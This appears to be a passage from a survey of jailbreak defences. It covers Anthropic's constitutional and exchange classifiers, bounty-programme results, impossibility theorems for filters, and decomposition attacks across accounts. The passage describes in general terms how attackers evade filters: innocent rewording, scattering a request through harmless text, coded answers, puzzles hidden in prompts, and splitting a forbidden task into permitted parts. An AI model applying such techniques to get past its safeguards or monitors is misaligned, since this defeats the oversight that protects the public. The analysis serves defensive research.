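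An output classifier can correctly flag an answer but stop it only after harmful text has gone through. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it, and another model judged 117 of the resulting fragments already harmful. Late stops therefore let harmful text through in about 1.2% of attempts, on top of the 3.3% that the system never blocked.

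### The 2025 test

Anthropic tested an early version with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and described the system's architecture to them. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer against a list of facts drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

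None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One had seemed to, because of the software flaw that released text after a flag. Nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The finding that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on requiring either all ten answers or that level of detail.

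Sharma and colleagues suspect that the scores overstated many of the partial successes. The most common winning tactics were rewording questions to sound innocent and drawing out very long answers that happened to match many items on the grading list. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary on the company's website, gives a different count of one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme, possibly because it refers to another round of testing or uses a looser standard.

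Sharma and colleagues argue for focusing on universal jailbreaks with a hypothetical 50-step process. A novice completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Their best participant got detailed answers to six questions in ten, so they assume detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial answers for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 7.7% with an unguarded model to about 2 in a million with a guarded one. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the novice gets only one try at each. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real person who fails a step can ask again, and they present the model only as an illustration.

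The prototype tested in the bounty programme refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it far too strict for commercial use. The low refusal rates often quoted come from a later version with narrower rules, which participants in the programme did not attack.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
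| Source of the attacks | About 183 active participants | Automatically generated prompts |
| Result | No report succeeded on all ten questions | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The later version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. False refusals were more common on chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues trained the improved classifiers on rules for all four kinds of weapon, the false-refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. So no version in the 2025 paper combined broad coverage, a low refusal rate and thousands of hours of testing by human attackers.

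### Reading the answer with its prompt

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Innocent names for chemicals got past the original output classifier, and attackers could defeat the prompt check by scattering a forbidden request through harmless material for the model to reassemble.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt check with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. They used the existing prompt classifier for this, and it worked well without special training when it also received the answer. In the test, it ran without a separate output classifier. The new arrangement needed about 50% more computation because the prompt classifier was larger than the old output classifier.

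In a second round of bounties, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the rebuilt 2025 design (18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (8.8 per million). The older design's rate was a little over twice as high.

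Two events are a weak basis for that ratio. If both designs were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the counts are compatible with an exchange classifier anywhere from twice as easy to break as the old design to nineteen times as hard. This interval is valid only if the vulnerabilities were independent, but participants often build on their earlier attacks. The two designs also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues expect that to matter little.

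The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it sees the prompt. If a disguise depends on the prompt, a classifier without the prompt lacks the information it needs, however well its developers train it. The time attackers spent also offers some support. Four attacks on the old design got at least half the detail on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours.

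### Cheaper checks on all traffic

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a small classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, better classifier. If the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, this uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer if the larger classifier clears it. The developers can therefore set the first threshold low. Their first cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, it reduced the computation used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

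The final version reduces computation further by using a linear probe. The probe multiplies each of the guarded model's internal values, called activations, by a weight learned in training, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

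Training the probe raises the problem of the shared opening again, and Cunningham and colleagues solve it differently. They first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at token t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged raw score, the sum runs over the tokens of the answer from the sixteenth on, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Take τ = 1 and three positions with raw scores of −3, −3 and 2, where negative means probably harmless. The weights are 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the answer is harmful, the probe pays almost nothing for having scored its opening as harmless. If the answer is harmless, nearly the whole loss falls on the false alarm at the third position.

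The probe missed around 1.4% of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, close to the miss rate of a classifier that uses far more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. For every exchange that the probe passes on to the classifier, the final system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's.

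These results probably overstate the probe's performance. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair in this comparison using the same exchanges on which they measured success, and the attackers in those exchanges were targeting other systems. Anthropic argues in its summary that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. These attacks cannot test that claim because nobody designed them to evade a probe.

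| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | about 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in running cost. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The improvement in refusals is less clear because its size depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary uses a baseline of 0.38%, which puts the final system's 0.05% rate 87% below the original, but the rate is only about 31% below that of the rebuilt 2025 design. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused slightly less than the final system.

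The evidence that the final system is stronger is suggestive at best. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. At the first cascade's rate, that many queries would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and participants would find one or none about half the time. Even at the rate of the rebuilt 2025 design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The test conditions also differed between rounds, because Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading lists before testing the cascades.

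Who does the testing may matter more than how many queries they send. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on every question, against the first cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that a skilled and determined attacker couldn't find one.

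### Why most flags may be false

Nearly every query in a bounty programme is an attack, but very few queries to a public service are, so a flag on a public service is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which ten are harmful, and its classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.05% of harmless ones. It would flag about 500 harmless conversations and at most ten harmful ones.

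| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | about 500 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | about 999,490 |

About one flag in 54 is correct, even though the classifier rarely misses a harmful conversation or flags a harmless one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 harmless conversations. The share of correct flags depends just as much on how common harmful conversations are. If 1,000 of the million conversations were harmful, the same classifier would produce about 950 correct flags and 500 false ones.

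An operator can reasonably block an answer on evidence this weak, because an innocent user loses only one reply. Wrongly closing an account is much more serious, and the operator would do it 53 times for every attacker caught. The ten harmful conversations and the 95% are both assumptions, though the 95% resembles Anthropic's 2025 result on generated attacks. Skilled attackers would probably evade the classifier more often.

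False flags also affect some users more than others. A chemist or a security engineer may see many, while a user who asks for recipes may never see one.

### The systems in use in 2026

Anthropic's most capable model now comes in two forms with the same weights. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is available to approved organisations with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a safety report from September, describes cybersecurity safeguards modelled on the 2026 design, in which a probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles flagged requests, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

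Anthropic has revised what its classifiers block several times. When it returned Fable 5 to service in July, it published a list of what they should block and allow. SecurityBrief UK reports that the list divides cybersecurity work into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and that Fable 5 blocks the first two. The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their own systems. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks attackers have more to gain. The company says the newer safeguards still block some harmless work while it tries to reduce false positives. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, also to reduce false positives.

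SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release in June, and that Anthropic denied it. Another jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique used in that second jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This figure does not show how well the classifier handles new attacks.

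For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired outside testers to attack the cybersecurity safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

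These results are good, but they come from a modest amount of testing. In the earlier bounty programme, the attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, more than Trajectory Labs spent in total. Gray Swan's zero successes in 100 harmful questions are consistent with a true success rate as high as 3% for such questions. The tests also covered the whole service, including the model's own refusals, so they do not show how much the classifiers contributed.

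Trajectory Labs showed that classifiers judging one request at a time can apply Anthropic's policy correctly to each request and still fail to prevent a forbidden task. In ten sessions, its testers divided such a task into requests the policy allows, such as fixes and explanations, without revealing the goal. Four sessions ended in a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the missing parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case the harm is small.

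Anthropic also reports finding no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to use and effective across many tasks on a highly capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same for that model. This is a weaker claim than saying that no universal jailbreak exists, because a universal attack that took experts months to find would not count as critical.

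OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI runs around it in its public service. OpenAI reports elsewhere that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. It had already added activation-based classifiers to the safeguards around GPT-5.6. OpenAI says its production classifiers make jailbreaks much harder, but the refusal scores don't measure how much harder.

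## Can any filter catch every harmful answer?

Better training reduces a classifier's mistakes, but for some policies no amount of work can remove them all. Computer scientists have proved this in three ways. One proof shows that no algorithm can apply certain policies correctly to every text. Another relies on codes that the filter cannot decode, and a third on puzzles that it lacks the time to solve. Real services only partly meet these proofs' assumptions. A separate argument, about answers that are harmless individually but harmful together, rests on weaker assumptions and matters more in practice.

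### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Suppose an operator forbids its model to write any program that deletes files. The filter must determine from a program's text whether the program would ever delete a file. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because a program that has deleted nothing after a year may still delete a file later, or may run forever without deleting any.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a perfect checker for this existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect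 checker can exist.

A perfect filter for file-deleting programs could also be used to check whether any program stops. Given any program e, we can build a new program that simulates e without touching any files, then deletes a file if e stops. The new program deletes a file exactly when e stops, so classifying it correctly also determines whether e stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this reasoning to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs or no programs have. Glukhov and colleagues applied the theorem to language models in 2023 and concluded that no filter, on prompts or on answers, can reliably recognise forbidden programs when the policy concerns what a program does.

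In November 2026, Amer and colleagues proved a more general result. They define a policy as any fixed set of forbidden texts and assume that the model could produce every possible string. Under that assumption, an exact guard, which blocks every forbidden text and nothing else, is possible if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate, because if an algorithm decides the policy, the operator can use it as the guard. For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a text w.

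1. Go through all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each, until one of them produces w. The search always ends, because every string is a possible output.
2. Give the guard that prompt together with w.
3. Read off the verdict, which is correct because the guard is exact.

These steps work for every w, so they are an algorithm that decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, no such algorithm exists, so the guard can't exist either. The search in the first step accounts for the guard reading the prompt as well as the answer, so showing a filter the prompt doesn't get around the theorem. Using a language model as the filter doesn't either, since a language model is also an algorithm.

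A guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a lookup table and get an exact guard, which is impossible. So a guard that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. Randomizing the verdicts doesn't help, because any randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

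Small changes to a policy can move it from one side of the line to the other.

| What the policy forbids | Decidable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a list | Yes | A string search finds the phrase |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | It follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
| False statements about addition alone | Yes | A known algorithm settles them all |
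| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No | A correct filter would settle which programs stop |
| Programs that do so within a million steps | Yes | The filter can run a million steps and watch |
| Messages that lead an ideal follower of instructions to a harmful action | No | The follower could carry out any program |

Unlike a person, the follower in the last row executes every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues say they have no theorem about persuasion. Their result as stated also doesn't cover the meaning rule about Paris, because that rule forbids pairs of prompt and answer rather than a fixed set of texts.

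They prove a parallel theorem for monitors, which watch a program's actions while it runs and can stop it. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids. This is easy when the policy is a list of harmful actions, since the monitor only has to stop the program just before it performs one. An operator can therefore prevent file deletion exactly, even though no filter can tell from a program's text whether it would delete anything. This supports checking an agent's tool calls with ordinary code, provided the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. But if the forbidden action is delivering harmful text to a reader, the monitor must first judge whether the text is harmful, which is the original problem.

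### Finite answers and average errors

Real models stop at a length limit, so the number of possible answers is finite. In principle, a table could hold the correct verdict on each one, so an exact guard exists even for an undecidable policy. Nobody could write out the table, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Amer and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit, but they add that a guard for one particular limit might still be available and need little computation. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that judging programs is still hard.

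The theorem also puts no lower limit on how often a filter errs in normal use. Some finite collection of texts covers all but a tiny share δ of what a service's users will receive. A guard could pass the permitted texts in that collection and block everything else. It would never release a forbidden text and would wrongly block a permitted one with probability below δ. It would still make infinitely many mistakes, but nearly all of them would involve texts that nobody asks for. However, no general method can build such guards for an undecidable policy, because building one requires knowing which texts in the collection are permitted.

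A low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker who seeks out the filter's mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the damage. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, each of these succeeds with probability σ, and a success does damage of at least λ, then the expected damage per use is at least α·σ·λ. For example, if one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, with a 1% chance of success and $10 million in damage from a success, the expected damage is at least $1 per use of the service, however rarely the filter errs for honest users. The bound also holds for decidable policies whenever the filter in use is imperfect.

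Amer and colleagues conclude that when X depends on meaning, a requirement never to output X should be replaced with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The advice is sensible, but an operator with an imperfect classifier would need it even if the theorem were false.

### Answers in a private code

A length limit doesn't help a filter if the reader can decode messages that the filter cannot. Glukhov and colleagues observe that encrypted instructions are as dangerous as plain ones if the reader has the key. They therefore require a policy about meaning to treat a text and its coded version alike whenever the reader can decode it. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter does not know which codes the reader knows. They prove that, under these assumptions, the policy must forbid either every answer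 or none.

Suppose a toy model has four possible answers, "Paris", "Lyon", "Nice" and "Lille", and the operator forbids only "Paris". One reader may have agreed on a code that swaps "Paris" and "Lyon". To that reader "Lyon" means Paris, so the filter has to block "Lyon" too. A second reader may have swapped "Paris" with "Nice", and a third with "Lille". The operator doesn't know which code a reader uses, so the filter has to block all four answers. The only other consistent policy permits all four. The general proof does the same with longer lists. It pairs some forbidden strings with an equal number of permitted ones and treats the pairing as the code.

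The mathematics is correct, but the definition of "forbidden" is too broad. It bans any text that some reader could decode into something harmful, however unlikely such a reader is. That includes a weather forecast and even the refusal "I am unable to answer", since either could be a code. Yet the ideal filter that Glukhov and colleagues define needs at least one permitted string to replace a blocked answer, and this definition leaves none. An operator would rather know how likely an answer is to give its reader forbidden content, which the theorem does not address. It does show that the text of an answer alone can never rule out a hidden meaning.

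A filter may be able to read the prompt as well as the answer, and the prompt is usually where the model learns the code. In the toy case, a filter that reads both could use the user's request to swap two city names to interpret "Lyon" correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover filters that use input and output together, as exchange classifiers do. They reply that a prompt can contain instructions as complicated as a program, so Rice's theorem also applies to judging the prompt.

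A filter can simply block any answer it cannot interpret. Modern encryption can keep an answer unreadable even to someone who watched the whole exchange, but the filter could still detect that the answer was unreadable and block it. This would cause more false refusals, for instance for students of cryptography. Harmful answers disguised as ordinary prose are harder to deal with, because they contain no obvious sign that something is hidden.

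The assumption about the model's abilities has become easier to meet. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made mistakes in arithmetic and might fail to apply a code. *Position*, the published version of the same work (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), reported that GPT-4 could already encrypt its answers and argued that the danger grows as models improve. An operator who relies on the model failing to encode its answers therefore has less protection with each new release.

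Amer and colleagues found that an exact guard exists for answers of limited length. This result is compatible with the private-code theorem because their policy fixes the set of forbidden strings in advance, while in the theorem the set depends on what the reader can decode.

### Filters with too little time

Even where an exact filter exists, it may take far too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study this problem using time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. The person who makes such a puzzle can do so quickly, but anyone else needs a long, predictable amount of computation to solve it.

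The classic puzzle asks the solver to square a number r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. n is the product of two primes, p and q, which only the maker knows. With n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver works through 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because the maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11, they can skip most of this work by replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40, which is 24. 2²⁴ also leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 55.

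In an example this small, the maker saves little work, and the repeating values would soon reveal a shortcut to others. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the maker still needs only a few thousand multiplications. The proofs assume that nobody else can avoid the t squarings, which must be done one after another, so extra computers don't speed them up.

Ball and colleagues prove one theorem about filters on prompts and another about filters on answers. The prompt theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of producing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A program writes varied text by making random choices, and the main step of the proof replaces those choices with the digits of a puzzle that conceals a harmful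 request. Because the digits look random, the prompt looks like any other. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but the filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle.

Two variants of this theorem show that attackers can also defeat filters that use more computation than the model, up to any practical amount. In the first, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the second, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both variants require a model that cooperates with attackers.

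The theorem about answers is stronger in that it holds even for filters that run for longer than the model and also have access to the prompt, but weaker in that it needs a specially built measure of harm as well as a specially built model. The model uses a puzzle to hide a message in its answers, and the measure solves the puzzle and rates each answer by its message. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure. Ball and colleagues think of the measure as the world, where the harm in a complex business plan, for example, may only become apparent later. They point out that when harm is easy to recognise from the text, an output filter is easy to build.

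The answer theorem has limited relevance to someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot, because in its main version the puzzle takes so long to solve that the user couldn't read the hidden message either. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but the guarantee then covers only filters with much less time than the solver. That case is at least imaginable, since an attacker may have days to work on one answer while a filter has to decide in seconds.

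No ordinary model searches for puzzles in the random choices behind a prompt, and Ball and colleagues admitted in 2025 that their models behave in a contrived way. Ball, Gluch and colleagues defend the construction in the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They argue that an outside body that cannot inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument about a regulator that must filter models from companies it doesn't trust, but it has less force for a company that trains both the model and the filter. The theorems also don't cover a filter that reads the model's internal values, as Anthropic's linear probe does.

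The 2026 version adds a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two open filters, both far smaller than current leading models. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the filters checked three models' answers to those prompts, Llama Guard 2 passed 59% to 67% of the answers, depending on the model, and ShieldGemma passed 83% to 90%. Disguising the prompts so that a model had to do some work to read them raised the pass rate in nine of ten combinations of filter and disguise. The experiment confirms that small filters miss a lot, but it doesn't test the theorems' claim that no fast filter could do better. The pass rates for answers also don't show how many of those answers were harmful.

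### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

A filter could judge every answer correctly and still fail if an attacker combines permitted answers. Glukhov and colleagues made this argument in 2023, calling the attack "mosaic prompts". For example, a harmful piece of software may consist of functions that each have legitimate uses. An attacker can request each function in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards, so the filter checks each one without access to the others or to the plan that connects them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a case in which attackers asked for even more ordinary material, such as cover letters and answers to interview questions.

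This argument does not depend on an undecidable policy, a secret code or a rigged model, and it applies to exact string filters as much as to classifiers. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, a capable model can convey a text one bit at a time through any filter that permits two different answers. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 answers. An attacker would also have to get the request for each bit past any check on prompts, so this limits what output filters can guarantee but is hardly a practical threat.

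The argument proves little when the attacker must know the whole to ask for the parts. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a person who knows which letters to request already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and say the risk must be judged case by case. The dangerous cases are those where the attacker knows roughly how the parts fit together but lacks the skill to make some of them. Trajectory Labs' testers got their working exploits by combining permitted answers from Claude Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model.

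### Measuring what leaks

If harm can build up over many answers, a yes-or-no verdict on each one measures the wrong thing. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose to measure how far a conversation moves the reader towards the correct answer to a forbidden question. Let p₀ be the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer beforehand and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

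p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

The first factor makes the measure depend on how confident the reader ends up in the right answer. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but after the second, the reader still knows almost nothing. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. Confidence in a wrong answer doesn't count as leakage, because a misled attacker is no problem for the operator.

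Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They kept biology and chemistry questions that a filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. A small model attacked a larger one by questioning it, while the filter checked both the questions and the answers. In one condition, the small model split the forbidden question into innocent-looking ones. In the other, it used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that keeps rewriting a prompt.

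| Attacker's model and subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, split questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

If the logarithms are natural, a reader who starts by guessing among four options scores 0.95 by reaching about 81% confidence in the right one, and 0.43 by reaching about 55%. Splitting the question leaked more in every row, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. It also set off the filter less often, in attacks that typically took six exchanges. The jailbreak had a harder task, because it had to get a direct answer to a question the filter recognised. The experiment shows that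 the filter leaked knowledge, but not how dangerous the leak was, because picking the right option on a test is far from being able to make anything.

If a mechanism keeps the expected leakage of any single answer below ε, then the expected total over k answers in separate conversations is guaranteed to be at most k·ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. That term is zero if, for example, the model's answers are deterministic. With ε = 0.01, a hundred answers could leak 1.0 in total, most of the 1.39 needed to go from a blind guess among four options to certainty.

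Glukhov and colleagues describe one mechanism that meets such a limit, but it makes the service far less useful. The service returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest expected leakage of any single answer. If one answer could leak the full 1.39, then an ε of 0.01 gives a t of 0.7%, so the service would answer about one question in 139. Honest users lose the same share of the service's value wherever the operator applies the mechanism. Glukhov and colleagues also show that, under any mechanism of this kind, an honest user can learn a lot only where the useful knowledge differs from what an attacker needs, or where the answers push attackers towards harmless conclusions.

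The approach borrows from research on privacy. Data holders once removed names from records and assumed this made people anonymous, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining details with other sources. Differential privacy, a method from 2006, adds noise to each reply to limit how much any one person's record can affect the results. But a database has a well-defined set of records to protect. To calculate t, a chatbot operator would need a list of all forbidden questions, an estimate of what attackers already believe, and the worst answer the model could give. No operator has these, so for now the theory explains why safety across many answers is hard to achieve but doesn't provide a usable filter.

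A different measure is how much information, in bits, a reply gives the attacker about a hidden target, such as whether an attack works or what a secret prompt contains. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, state that an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the information per reply. This cannot be true in general. If one reply reveals the result of a fair coin toss, it leaks one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error rate of 1%. Their measurements on seven models are more useful. Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred with token probabilities as well, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. These figures measure the effort of finding an attack, not how much dangerous knowledge the answers contain.

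### Recognising the parts of one task

An obvious reply to the composition argument is to have the filter keep track of the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes that such a monitor should raise an alarm once the messages so far contain enough evidence of a harmful aim, and in time to prevent the harm. Without enough evidence, an alarm would be a guess that also affects honest users. The monitor also has to link related messages, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

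*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves how much protection is lost when the defender doesn't know who will combine the answers. It assumes the defender remembers every request and knows exactly what each answer would contribute to each harmful task. Even so, three strangers asking for three parts can look identical to a single attacker asking for them from three accounts. Reading the draft answers or the model's internal values doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the model computes these from the requests, which are the same in both.

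The cost depends on how many honest users want the same parts. Suppose that a task needs several parts, and that 99 honest requests arrive for every attacker's request even for the least popular one. To stop the attack for certain, the defender has to block all 100 requests for that part. If it will wrongly block only B honest requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can reach is

1 − B/D

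where D is the number of honest requests at stake, here 99. Blocking ten of them on average still leaves the attacker with a 90% chance. This holds for an attacker who tries once, and further attempts make matters worse. If each of four parts has an even chance of getting through, a single attempt at each yields the whole set 6% of the time, but five independent attempts at each yield it 88% of the time.

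Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and on 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. A defence could refuse at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences they tried either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

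The experiment's setup favours the attacker, because Sun and colleagues kept only tasks that split cleanly into acceptable parts and generated honest requests to match each part. When few honest people want a particular part, D is small and the defender can block that part while refusing few honest requests. The defender also does better when honest users keep long-standing accounts and attackers have to open new ones, because it can then be more suspicious of requests from new accounts. A defender who knew which accounts shared their answers could block just the last missing part, stopping every attack without refusing any honest requests. Checking identities or charging for new accounts brings a service closer to this ideal, but somewhat reduces its users' privacy and access.

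## How much does knowing the defence help an attacker?

An experimenter could measure how much knowing a defence helps by comparing two attackers with the same skill, budget and target, only one of whom has been told how the defence works. Researchers have rarely done this. Most studies compare old attacks with new ones designed for the defence, and the attackers who design the new ones usually get more tries and more feedback as well as more knowledge.

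### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first learned to test against adaptive attackers while trying to protect image classifiers from slightly altered pictures. Many papers proposed defences, and the developers of these defences often tested them on pictures altered with existing methods.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures, using attacks that fooled the classifier and the detector together. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven stopped attacks by making the classifier's gradient useless or misleading, while leaving its errors in place. The usual attack follows this gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. Attacks that worked around the bad gradients defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other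 partly.

Testing defences against adaptive attacks had become standard by 2020, but Florian Tramèr and three colleagues still broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. An adaptive attack may fail only because the tester chose a poor one.

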